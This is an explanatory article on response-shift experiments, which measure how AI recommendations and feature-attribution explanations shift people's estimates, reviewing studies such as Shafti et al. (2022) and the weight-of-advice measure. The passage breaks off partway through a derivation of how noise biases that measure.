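# Response-shift experiments: measuring how AI recommendations and explanations change human decisions

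## What is a response shift, and where does the measure come from?

A response-shift experiment measures how far a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system moves a person's decision. The person answers a question alone, sees what the system recommends, and then answers again. Researchers use the difference between the two answers to measure the system's influence. They have used the method with paid online volunteers and with doctors, often to test whether explaining the recommendation changes how people use it.

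In one trial, a participant might see a few facts about a pupil at a Portuguese secondary school. He has failed two classes and been absent 14 times, studies between five and ten hours a week, wants to go on to higher education, and has a mother with a degree. The participant predicts that he will score 13 on his final test, on a scale from 0 to 20. The screen then shows a computer model's prediction, 10, and a small chart of the facts that pushed it up or down. The participant may keep or change her answer, and she changes it to 12. These numbers are invented, but *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (Shafti, Derks and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of this kind that used real school records.

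Her first response is 13 and her final response is 12, so the response shift, which is the difference between them, is one point. Some researchers instead compare answers to the same case with and without the AI, and that difference also counts as a response shift. The gap is the distance between the first response and the recommendation, here three points. A shift means little without the gap, because one point covers a tenth of a ten-point gap but all of a one-point gap. In quality-of-life research, "response shift" instead means a change in a patient's internal standards that leads them to rate the same state of health differently later on.

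### Trust and reliance

Shafti and colleagues present the shift as a measure of trust, but that term is open to dispute. Scharowski's dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adopts the most common definition in the field, which treats trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent will help her reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how far a person's decision follows a system's advice.

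A participant's trust in the model can easily differ from her reliance on it. Someone who thinks poorly of the model but knows nothing about Portuguese schools may copy its answer because she has nothing better to go on. Another may think highly of the model and still keep her answer of 13 because she once taught a similar pupil. A participant whose first guess is 10 will show no shift, whatever her attitude, because the model's answer is also 10. Scharowski describes the link between trust and reliance as probabilistic, meaning that more trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. He objects to studies that define trust as the share of cases in which people follow the machine, because that share measures reliance. When a questionnaire and a behavioural measure then disagree, the findings look contradictory even though one concerns trust and the other reliance.

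Scharowski cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject measure trust by questionnaire, and another that more than half of the studies reword questionnaires from other fields, usually without checking that the new wording still measures the same attitude. Shafti and colleagues add that self-reports vary from person to person and are biased towards answers that seem desirable. Physiological signals such as gaze or brain activity avoid that problem, but they require special equipment and are hard to interpret. A response shift takes almost no effort to record and yields a number on every trial.

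That number still measures reliance. Shafti and colleagues acknowledge that they "dramatically simplify" a complex concept by equating the two. A researcher who wants to know whether an attitude led to the behaviour has to measure the attitude too.

### Advice from other people

Psychologists had been asking people a question, giving them advice and asking again for more than two decades before anyone called the change in answer a response shift. In their version, the judge-advisor design, one person (the judge) forms an opinion, receives an adviser's opinion and then decides. The judge alone makes the final decision, unlike in experiments on committees whose members must agree. The usual reference for the design is Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Sah et al. (2013) list it among several early studies in which confident advisers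 were more persuasive. They also note that confidence often went together with accuracy in these studies, so the judges had some reason to trust confident advisers.

*Taking Advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) suggests that people can move towards advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Harvey and Fischer trained people to different levels on a judgment task, then withdrew all feedback and offered them advice. Everyone took more advice from advisers with more experience than their own, as people trying to improve their judgments would. But even experienced judges gave some weight to novices' advice, apparently because they were reluctant to turn down help altogether. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as a way of sharing responsibility for a possible mistake.

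The best-known result of this research is that people shift too little toward the advice they receive. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this tendency egocentric discounting, because people give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own. They also found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

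*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) measures the discounting. Thirty students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then answered the same questions again, this time seeing their own first guess and an adviser's guess, which the computer had picked at random from a pool of 50 guesses by other students. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, and they never saw the correct dates. In the sample question, the student's first guess is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830, a gap of 75 years.

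Weight of advice is the shift divided by the gap, so it is 0 when the judge ignores the advice and 1 when she adopts it in full. The mean was 0.27, and a student who moved by that proportion would have ended up near 1885. The canal opened in 1869, almost halfway between the two guesses. The weight varied widely across trials, and was 0.3 or less after rounding in 58% of them and 0.7 or more in 22%.

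The students gave the advice less weight than they should have. Their advisers came from the same population and were, if anything, slightly better, with an average error of about 50 years against the students' 56. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. But considering a second opinion at all brought most of the benefit. The weights the students chose cut their average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years, and adding 0.17 to the weight on every trial would have improved accuracy by only another 3 to 6%, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

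The weight also depended on the judge and on how far the advice was from the judge's first guess. The more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the less accurate half gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, Yaniv varied the distance between the advice and the first guess. The weight fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice among the better-informed participants, but showed no clear pattern among the rest. So the weight of advice can vary even when the judge and adviser stay the same.

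A third experiment bears most directly on how to interpret a shift. The computer generated advice by adding a set number of years to each of the 76 participants' first guesses or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. Participants gave this advice weights between 0.23 and 0.38, similar to those the first group had given real advice. They mildly favoured advice that pointed the right way, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Their average error was 65.6 years before the advice and 63.4 after it.

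Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but see only a number from the adviser. He finds it less convincing that they flatter themselves or feel bound by their earlier answers. The students in his experiments answered in private, did not have to justify their answers and stood to gain from accuracy, and those who knew less gave more weight to advice. However, the experiments did not vary how much of the adviser's reasoning the judge could see, so they support his explanation only indirectly.

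*Seeking advice*, a later paper on the same design, calls this underweighting of advice the most consistent finding in the area, but it is less clear whether it is a fault. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* grants that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that too much trust can do serious harm outside the laboratory. A habit of caution that costs a few shekels in an experiment with honest advisers might be sensible elsewhere.

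### Combining uncertain cues

The other source of the method is research on perception. A person can judge the size of a box by sight and by touch, but neither sense is exact. According to the Bayesian account, the brain combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the more reliable one, such as touch in a dark room. Shafti and colleagues say that experiments on this process, called cue combination, inspired their method. They treat the person's own belief as one cue and the AI's recommendation as another, so the change from the first response to the final one shows how the person combined them.

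In both lines of research, the final answer is therefore a weighted mixture, but the expected weights differ. Yaniv's students gave about a quarter of the weight to advisers as accurate as themselves. If they had weighted opinions by reliability alone, they should have given close to half, at least if the students' and advisers' errors were independent. A small shift towards an AI's recommendation may likewise reflect a person's ordinary tendency to favour her own opinion, and does not by itself show that she thinks the AI is unreliable.

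The perceptual work also helps explain why Shafti and colleagues ask for answers on a continuous scale. Their practical example is the AI Clinician, which recommends exact doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients in intensive care. A doctor who had one dose in mind and sees a different one recommended can choose any amount in between, and a yes-or-no record of whether she followed the system would not show how far she moved toward the recommendation.

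Many experiments ask participants to choose between two options. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used the judge-advisor design to study advice from several AI models at once. In one task, participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more or less than 50,000 dollars a year, read the AI advice and judged again. A choice between "more" and "less" cannot show a partial shift toward the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba also asked participants to rate their confidence before and after the advice, which can show a shift even when the answer stays the same.

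### What an explanation contains

If Yaniv is right that people discount advice because they cannot see the adviser's reasons, then showing them the reasons should increase the shift, or at least make people more selective about which advice they follow. People can ask a human adviser for reasons, but a neural network that predicts grades returns only a number, so researchers need a separate method to produce something that resembles a reason.

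The usual explanation is a feature attribution, which lists how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. Shafti and colleagues used LIME, one of the most popular methods. LIME creates many altered versions of a pupil's record, with fewer absences, say, or a different number of past failures. It runs the model on every version and fits a much simpler formula that approximates the model's predictions for similar pupils. The formula's weights are the explanation, and LIME draws them as bars, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other.

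SHAP, the other well-known method, produces a similar list by a different route. It starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the prediction for this pupil among the inputs, so that the contributions add up exactly. For the pupil in the opening example, and a model with only five inputs, the result might look like this (the figures are again invented):

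| Input | Contribution to the predicted grade |
|---|---|
| Average prediction for all pupils | 11.0 |
| Two past class failures | −2.1 |
| 14 absences | −0.8 |
| Wants to go on to higher education | +0.9 |
| Studies five to ten hours a week | +0.5 |
| Mother has a degree | +0.5 |
| Prediction for this pupil | 10.0 |

Participants do not always see such a list in full. Tsuchiya and Baba used SHAP to identify the three inputs that contributed most to each prediction, then used a language model, GPT-4o, to describe them in a few sentences of ordinary prose. Participants are therefore responding partly to the wording and to the choice of what to leave out.

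An attribution describes the model rather than the pupil. The −2.1 in the table means that the model lowered its prediction because of the two failures. It does not mean that the failures will lower his grade by 2.1 points, or that they cause poor grades at all. The participant also can't tell from the list whether 10 is a good prediction, because LIME and SHAP produce equally orderly lists for predictions that are badly wrong. To notice an error, she has to compare the listed reasons with what she knows about pupils.

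## What did the first response-shift experiment with AI find?

Engineers have invented many ways of explaining an AI's predictions, but Shafti and colleagues argued that researchers rarely quantify how these explanations affect the people who read them. They recruited 167 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay, and had them predict school grades with an AI's help, in a procedure they called the response shift paradigm. The paper is a preprint from February 2022, and Imperial College London's repository lists it as a working paper, with no journal version.

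The procedure was in use before it had this name. In *Are you sure?* (2020), Burkart, Robert and Huber asked 80 Mechanical Turk workers to predict grades from the same school records, look at a model's prediction and predict again. Shafti and colleagues added a long practice period, a deliberately worsened AI, and explanations that did not belong to the predictions shown with them.

### The task

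The records describe pupils at two public secondary schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal. Cortez and Silva assembled them in *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance* (2008) from school reports and a questionnaire that pupils filled in during class in the 2005–2006 school year. There are 395 records for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese. Shafti and colleagues used 30 facts about each pupil, which they grouped under family, school and "other". These include the mother's job and how much alcohol the pupil drinks on workdays.

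That list omits grades from earlier in the year, and the final grade is hard to predict without them. For Portuguese, Cortez and Silva's best model had an error of 1.32 points when given both earlier grades and 2.67 when given neither. Predicting the average grade for every pupil produced an error of 3.23, so the personal facts reduced the error by only about half a point. For mathematics, the corresponding errors were 1.75, 3.90 and 4.59. These are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily than a simple average does. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the records, also warns that the final grade is harder to predict without the earlier ones, but adds that such a prediction is much more useful.

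Participants first completed 30 practice trials with feedback, so they could learn how grades relate to the facts and how much to trust the AI. In each of the 30 test trials that followed, they predicted the grade, marked which facts they had used, and set a range around their answer to show how confident they were. The page showed how many points they would score if they were right, with fewer points for a wider range. The AI's prediction then appeared on the same grade bar as their own, with an explanation in some branches of the experiment, and they gave their final response. The session took about an hour.

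### The twelve branches

Shafti and colleagues varied three things, which gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of the experiment.

The first was the quality of the AI. The researchers trained two neural networks with different learning rates, which control how much a network adjusts at each step of training. The good AI had an error of 2.90 points and the poor AI an error of 4.1. The good AI was consistently more accurate than the participants, while the poor AI was at best about as accurate as most of them. Shafti and colleagues do not say whether the grades were for mathematics or Portuguese. If they were for Portuguese, the poor AI was probably less accurate than predicting the average grade for every pupil.

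The explanation also varied. One group of participants saw only the prediction, a second also saw a LIME chart from the AI that made it, and a third saw the prediction with a LIME chart from the other AI. The paper calls the two charts "good" and "poor" explanations. These labels are misleading because LIME produced both charts in the same way, so "matched" and "mismatched" describe them better.

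Suppose, again with invented figures, that the poor AI predicts 8 for a pupil, mainly because he travels a long way to school, while the good AI predicts 13, mainly because he studies hard. A participant with the poor AI and a mismatched explanation would see the prediction 8 next to bars that explain a 13, and may notice the mismatch if she reads them closely. The comparison therefore tests whether people react to an explanation that belongs to a different prediction, not whether LIME is better or worse than other methods. The mismatched chart shown with the poor AI also came from the more accurate model, so it may have been a better guide to which facts matter than the matching one.

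Finally, only some participants saw explanations during practice. They studied explanations for 30 pupils, with feedback each time, and could have learned a good deal about grades before the test began, which matters for interpreting the results.

### Errors and shifts

Participants with the good AI made significantly smaller errors in their final responses than in their first ones (p < 0.01). With the poor AI, the improvement was not significant. The good AI also shifted responses more than the poor AI did (p < 0.05). Shafti and colleagues conclude that people could tell the systems apart from their experience in practice and put more trust in the one with the better record.

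The explanations had more complicated effects, and errors and shifts did not always rise and fall together. The table lists the reported comparisons among participants who had the same AI.

| AI | Explanations compared | Final error | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Matched against none | Lower with matched (p < 0.05) | Smaller with matched (p < 0.05) |
| Good | Matched against mismatched | Lower with matched (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
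| Good | Mismatched against none | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Poor | Matched against none | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Poor | Matched against mismatched | Lower with matched (p < 0.01) | Larger with matched (p < 0.0001) |
| Poor | Mismatched against none | No significant difference | Smaller with mismatched (p < 0.0001) |

In the first row, people who saw the good AI's prediction without an explanation changed their estimates more than people who also saw a matched explanation, but their final estimates were further from the true grades.

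Shafti and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have helped people make better shifts. For example, a participant might guess 13 for a pupil whose true grade is 10, and 12 for a pupil whose true grade is 13. The AI predicts 10 for the first pupil and 9 for the second. If she can't tell a good prediction from a bad one, she might move two points towards the AI both times. Her answers would be 11 and 10, with an average shift of 2 and an average error of 2. If an explanation shows her that the second prediction is based on something silly, she might adopt the AI's answer for the first pupil and keep her own for the second. Her average shift would fall to 1.5 and her average error to 0.5.

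But explanations may have reduced final errors without helping people judge the AI's predictions. The comparison is between different groups of people, and it uses their final errors rather than their improvement from first response to final response. If explanations during practice taught people which facts matter, their first guesses would have been closer to the truth, and usually closer to a good AI's predictions as well. They would then have finished with smaller errors even if they weighed the predictions no better than anyone else. Comparing the branches that had explanations during practice with those that did not would help to separate these accounts, as would comparing how much each group improved.

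With the poor AI, mismatched explanations produced the smallest shifts. People who had already learned to doubt the system may have taken the odd-looking chart as another reason to ignore it. They ended with larger errors than people who saw matched explanations, who moved further towards the same poor AI. Yaniv's students also gained from advisers who were no better than they were. When two people make different mistakes, an answer between theirs is often better than either. The poor AI may have been accurate enough to provide some of this benefit, although the overall improvement with it was not significant.

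Shafti and colleagues also found that people whose first responses were further from the truth shifted more (r = 0.31, p < 0.001). They take this to mean that people who are worse at the task are more willing to defer to the AI. The correlation is modest and accounts for about a tenth of the variation in shifts. Some of it may also arise because a person who is far from the truth is usually far from an accurate AI's recommendation too, and so has more room to move. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025), doctors' adjustments also grew with their distance from the AI's recommendation.

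Every comparison of raw shifts in the table has the same difficulty, because none of them accounts for the gap. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) plots each shift against the gap. Researchers from Imperial did something similar when they later studied doctors' prescriptions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues calculated the weight of advice, following Yaniv.

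### Two versions of one result

In their discussion, Shafti and colleagues describe the effect of explanations quite differently. They write that people trusted the good AI's predictions more, and that the presence of an explanation, "irrespective of its quality (!)", added to the shift. They suggest that participants found it reassuring just to see an explanation and did not examine what it said.

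This contradicts the results section, which refers to the same figure but reports that shifts with the good AI were larger with no explanation than with a matched one, and gives a significance test for that difference. No such test supports the discussion's version. With the good AI, mismatched explanations made no significant difference to the shift. With the poor AI, matched explanations made no significant difference and mismatched ones reduced the shift. So no comparison with the no-explanation condition shows that an explanation made people shift more, and the results section is the more reliable account.

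With the good AI, matched and mismatched explanations produced shifts that did not differ detectably, and on this point the discussion is consistent with the reported tests. This is weak evidence that people ignored the quality of the explanation, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, and people with matched explanations finished closer to the true grades, which suggests that the content of the chart made a difference to them. Elsewhere in the discussion, Shafti and colleagues say that the quality of explanations matters more than their presence.

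In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) repeat the mistaken account of the grade experiment given in the earlier paper's discussion. They write that the shift was greater when people saw an explanation, whatever its quality, and call this a potential form of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine uncritically. Aldo Faisal is an author of both papers. In the 2023 experiment, intensive care doctors shifted their prescriptions by about as much with an explanation as without one. In the reported tests from the grade experiment, explanations did not increase the shift among lay people either, so those tests do not support the contrast between doctors and lay people that the mistaken account suggests.

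### Do explanations increase the shift in other experiments?

The 2022 data do not support the discussion's version, but it could still be true of people in general, and the earlier experiment by Burkart and colleagues found something close to it. They assigned 20 people to each of four conditions and asked everyone to predict the grades of five pupils. Three groups received predictions from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees and is hard for a person to follow. One group saw only the prediction, one also saw a LIME explanation of it, and one also saw explanations of three representative pupils. The fourth group received predictions from a simpler linear model that listed which facts raised or lowered grades.

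| What participants saw | Error of first response | Error of final response | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no explanation | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Random forest, LIME explanation of the prediction | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Random forest, explanations of three example pupils | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |
| Linear model with its list of influential facts | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |

People gave the random forest significantly more weight when it came with an explanation, and those who saw the LIME explanation of the prediction also ended with significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation. But the people who saw the linear model gave it the most weight of all, although its average error was larger (4.64 points, against 2.90 for the random forest), and they finished with the largest errors. Burkart and colleagues had told each group the average error of its own model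 but not that of the other, so participants could not compare the two.

Burkart and colleagues say their main finding was that participants made no extra use of the interpretable model, but that doesn't fit these numbers either. Participants gave the linear model significantly more weight than the unexplained random forest, and about the same weight as the explained ones. As in the 2022 paper, the figures and tests are more reliable than the summary.

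Explanations raised the weight of advice in Burkart and colleagues' experiment but did not raise the shift in Shafti and colleagues' 2022 experiment. The two results may be less opposed than they look, because only Burkart and colleagues divided the shift by the gap. Practice could also explain the difference. Shafti's participants had watched the AI succeed or fail 30 times before the test, whereas Burkart's had only an average error and a handful of predictions. Someone who has not seen an AI at work may take an explanation as a sign that it is competent, which someone who has seen its record needs less. Neither experiment tested this idea.

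Results from more recent experiments also vary. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which used student and census datasets, participants followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with a neutrally worded explanation, but the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. In the house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people could use the AI's estimate instead of their own. Those who had seen feature-importance scores, the sort of information LIME gives, chose the AI's estimate no more often than those who had seen no explanation.

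*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw the prediction and the explanation in separate steps. Accuracy rose significantly from 37.0% after participants saw the prediction. The explanation did not raise it further, and accuracy afterward was 48.8%. Average confidence barely changed after the prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. In the 2022 experiment, participants saw the prediction and explanation together, so each participant's shift combines the reactions to both.

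### A common scale for explanations

Beyond testing LIME, Shafti and colleagues hoped that the response shift would let researchers compare explanation methods "on a common currency and task" and so help determine which methods suit which users and applications. They also proposed feeding the shift back into an AI system so that it could learn to adjust its influence, but warned that people might trust such a system more than they should.

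The proposed common scale would let researchers compare explanation methods whose outputs may be as different as a bar chart and a paragraph of text. No technical score applies naturally to both, but the effect of each on a person's grade prediction can be measured in points. A researcher could keep the pupils, the AI and the instructions the same, change only the explanation, and compare the final answers.

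The 2022 experiment shows that such a trial is practical, but it does not compare explanation methods, because every explanation in it came from LIME. Its results also show a problem with ranking conditions by shift alone. With the good AI, the no-explanation condition would rank above the matched LIME chart, although people who saw the chart made better predictions. The shift measures how much each display changed people's predictions, but judging which display helped them requires the final errors, which Shafti and colleagues could calculate only because they knew the true grades.

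Their other conclusions are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The participants were online workers predicting grades from a table of facts, and Shafti and colleagues say that experts, images or higher stakes might produce different results. They asked participants three questions about their attitudes to AI but did not report the answers, so the paper doesn't show whether people with a better opinion of AI shifted more. Because the practice period came first, the shifts show how people respond to an AI whose record they already know, which may differ from how they respond to one that is new to them.

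The groups were also small. If the 167 participants were spread evenly, each of the 12 branches had about 14 people, or about 28 for each combination of AI and explanation when the two kinds of practice are pooled. Shafti and colleagues ran their tests on averages for each pupil rather than for each participant, so it is uncertain how well the results would hold for new participants. The difference between no explanation and a matched one under the good AI was significant only at the 5% level, and should count as provisional until someone repeats the experiment with larger groups.

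## How is a shift turned into a number?

Shafti and colleagues averaged the size of each shift, while Yaniv divided each shift by the gap between the person's first answer and the advice. The two measures can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose participant A answers 10, sees advice of 14 and finishes at 12, while participant B answers 13, sees the same advice and finishes at 14. A has the larger shift (2 versus 1), but B scores higher on Yaniv's measure (1 versus 0.5).

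| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shift | Size of (final − first), ignoring the sign | 2 | 1 |
| Signed shift | final − first | +2 | +1 |
| Weight of advice | (final − first) / (advice − first) | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Agreement | Does the final response equal the advice? | No | Yes |

One person, A, may move twice as far toward the advice as another, B, even though A goes only halfway and B adopts the advice in full. The advice influenced A more if influence means distance moved, but B more if it means the proportion of the gap closed between the initial answer and the advice.

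Absolute shift leaves out direction as well as the gap. If A had gone from 10 to 8, away from the advice, her absolute shift would still be 2. Signed shift keeps the direction, but its average can mislead. If one person moves up two points towards high advice and another moves down two points towards low advice, the average is zero, although both followed the advice. Researchers can avoid this by counting movement towards the advice as positive and movement away from it as negative, but the result still depends on how much room each person had to move.

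Weight of advice takes into account the gap between a person's first answer and the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) illustrates why this matters with a participant whose final prediction is close to the model's. Her weight of advice is high if she started far away and changed her mind, but low if she started close by and changed nothing. The weight does not show the absolute size of a change. A doctor who adopts a recommended dose one unit from her own gets a weight of 1, and so does a doctor who adopts one 100 units away, although only the second patient's treatment changes much.

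None of these measures records a change in confidence, so a shift of zero does not show that the advice had no effect. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), most people who received advice close to their own estimates kept their answers but became more confident in them.

### Choices between options

When people choose between options, researchers usually count answers. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed to the AI's answer.

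Agreement can be high without any influence, because people often choose the AI's answer before they see its advice. Suppose one person agrees with the AI on 70 of 100 cases at first and switches to its answer on 12 of the other 30. Another agrees on 80 at first and switches on 2 of the other 20. Both end with 82% agreement, but their switch fractions are 40% and 10%.

The two measures differed in one of Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, where participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with advice from one, three or five AI models. Average agreement with the models' majority rose from 0.80 with one model to 0.85 with five, a statistically significant difference. The switch fraction rose from 0.33 to 0.40, but that difference was not statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that the larger panel had not increased reliance.

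A rough calculation from these averages supports their caution. If nobody abandoned an answer that the AI shared, initial agreement must have been about 70% with one model and 75% with the majority of five. Even if people switched no more often, that difference would account for about three of the five percentage points by which final agreement rose. But the switch fraction varied widely between participants, and each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in switching.

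The switch fraction leaves out people who start with the AI's answer and then abandon it, and it doesn't count a loss of confidence unless the person switches answers. It also doesn't show whether switching helped, which requires measures that use the correct answer.

### Zero gaps, overshooting and moving away

If the first response equals the advice, the weight of advice is undefined because its formula divides by the gap between them, which is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason, explaining that nobody can tell whether the person kept her own answer or adopted the adviser's.

 

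Dropping these cases is unavoidable, but it can change the sample systematically. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, the advice on ordinary trials was always correct, so the 16 trials that the researchers removed because of a zero gap were the ones in which participants' first answers were already correct.

When the gap between the first answer and the advice is very small, small shifts change the weight a lot, because the weight is the shift divided by the gap. Someone who answers 13 and sees advice of 14 gets a weight of 0 by staying at 13, 1 by moving up one point and 2 by moving up two. If the gap were ten points, each point of movement would change the weight by only 0.1.

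A weight can also be above 1, if a person goes past the advice, or negative, if they move away from it. Researchers handle these cases differently, and the choice of rule can change the average considerably. The table applies several published rules to four invented trials, all with advice of 14.

| Rule | 10 to 12 | 10 to 15 | 10 to 8 | 13 to 16 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 3 | 1.06 |
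| Cut to the range 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Cut to the range −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Remove trials outside 0 to 1 | 0.5 | removed | removed | removed | 0.50 |
| Ignore signs, set values above 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ignore signs, remove values above 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | removed | 0.75 |

Schultze and colleagues limited weights to the range from 0 to 1, as is common. A study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used limits of −1 and 1, so that movement away from the AI still counted. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed every case outside the range, but 97% of its cases fell inside.

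Ignoring the signs is riskier, because a person who moves from 10 to 8 gets the same weight as one who moves from 10 to 12. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* used this version and lowered weights above 1 to 1. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* also used it and excluded weights above 2 or below −1. The lower limit could not exclude anything with the formula as printed, because a ratio of two absolute values is never negative.

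Out-of-range weights are rare in some experiments and common in others. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that 26% of weights fell outside the range. Its 89 participants judged the proportions of two colours in a display and answered with a slider. The machine's recommendation was often so close to the first response that a slightly imprecise mouse movement could put the final response beyond the recommendation or move it in the wrong direction. When the recommendations became less accurate, and so tended to be further from the first response, the share of weights above 1 fell from 14.3% to 6.9%.

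Cutting such values also introduces bias. Suppose someone ignores the advice but places the slider slightly to one side of her first response on one trial and slightly to the other side on the next, which gives weights of −0.2 and 0.2. These correctly average to 0. After cutting, the weights are 0 and 0.2, which average to 0.1. Similarly, a person who means to adopt the advice in full and gets weights of 0.8 and 1.2 ends up with an average of 0.9 instead of 1.

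### What an average can conceal

A mean weight of 0.3 can arise because people move about a third of the way towards the advice each time, or because they ignore it on 70% of trials and adopt it in full on the other 30%. This second pattern can occur within one person's answers or between people, with some always ignoring the AI and others always copying it. A hospital would want to know which pattern its staff follow, because advice to "rely on the AI a little more" suits neither those who always ignore it nor those who always copy it.

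*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) separately reports how often participants changed their answers at all, which it calls the activation rate, and the weights among those who did. The activation rate differed significantly between advice labelled as coming from an AI and advice labelled as human. A single mean would have combined that difference with any difference in how far participants moved their answers.

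A histogram of individual weights can also reveal a mixture, but cutting off the values at 0 and 1 can create a false one. In the slider experiment, the cut weights piled up at 0 and 1, as though many participants either ignored or adopted the recommendation. Those peaks disappeared when the researchers plotted the original values. They suggest using the slope of shift against gap instead of the mean of cut weights, since a slope can include every trial. Soll and Larrick had earlier found similar peaks, but only 4.6% of their weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1, so cutting could not have produced most of the weights at those two values.

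In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) also recommend regression, arguing that ratios of differences "pose several measurement problems". Their models estimate the weight from the judgments and let it vary between people and between questions. In a poster, Rebholz (2023) shows how the same model can include a person's expertise and the source of the advice, to test whether either changes the weight.

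### Two artefacts of absolute shift

People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and absolute shift counts every change as positive. Suppose a participant ignores the AI, but her answers vary randomly around the same belief with a standard deviation of one point. If the variation is normally distributed and independent, the average absolute difference between her two answers is about 1.13 points, while the average signed difference is zero. A mean absolute shift of one point may therefore reflect only inconsistency, and researchers need a second-look control to find out.

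Absolute shift also grows with the gap. In their first experiment, Schultze and colleagues asked 27 students to estimate the distances between European capitals. The computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's first estimate by 5% to 75%. The students' shift grew almost linearly with the distance between the advice and their first estimate. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in food, gave the same result.

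Even after the shift is divided by the gap, the resulting weight still depends partly on the gap's size. The students ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time, so its average weight was low. The average weight rose steeply as advice got farther away, then slowly declined. Yaniv's categories of near and far advice were too broad to show this pattern.

Shafti and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the error of the first response and the absolute shift. The shift's dependence on the gap can produce such a correlation even when people do not differ in how much they rely on the AI. Suppose the AI is always exactly right and everyone gives its recommendation a weight of 0.3. A person two points from the true grade will shift by 0.6, and a person eight points away will shift by 2.4. Error and shift would be perfectly correlated, although everyone relied on the AI to the same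 degree.

The real AIs made errors, so some people who were far from the truth were close to the recommendation, which would weaken the correlation between first error and shift. Inconsistent answers could strengthen it, because someone who misplaces the slider by five points and corrects it on the second attempt has both a large first error and a large shift, whatever the AI recommended. The correlation could therefore appear even if everyone relied on the AI equally. Shafti and colleagues may still be right that weaker participants deferred more, since Yaniv's less accurate students did give advice more weight, but testing this would require comparing people whose first answers were similarly far from the recommendation.

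### Noise in the first response

Noise also distorts the weight of advice, and the direction of the distortion depends on how researchers combine the trials. The algebra below is derived from the definitions above, not from the cited studies.

Suppose that a person's first response differs from her underlying belief by a random error e, perhaps because she rounded carelessly or misplaced the slider. The error averages zero and has variance s². After seeing the advice, she starts from her belief and not from the number she entered, and moves a proportion w of the way to the advice. Then:

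- measured shift = w × (advice − belief) − e
- measured gap = (advice − belief) − e

An error in a participant's first answer affects both the gap between that answer and the advice and the shift to her final answer. If she accidentally starts too far from the advice, both are inflated, and her later correction looks like a response to the advice.

Let V be the variance of the true gaps, meaning the distances from belief to advice, and let the errors be independent of them. Regressing the measured shift on the measured gap then gives an expected slope of

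(wV + s²) / (V + s²),

which is higher than w whenever w is below 1. Averaging the individual ratios gives approximately

w − (1 − w)s²/g²

for a true gap g that is large relative to the noise. This is lower than w. An error towards the advice shrinks the denominator, and so lowers the ratio by more than an equal error in the other direction raises it.

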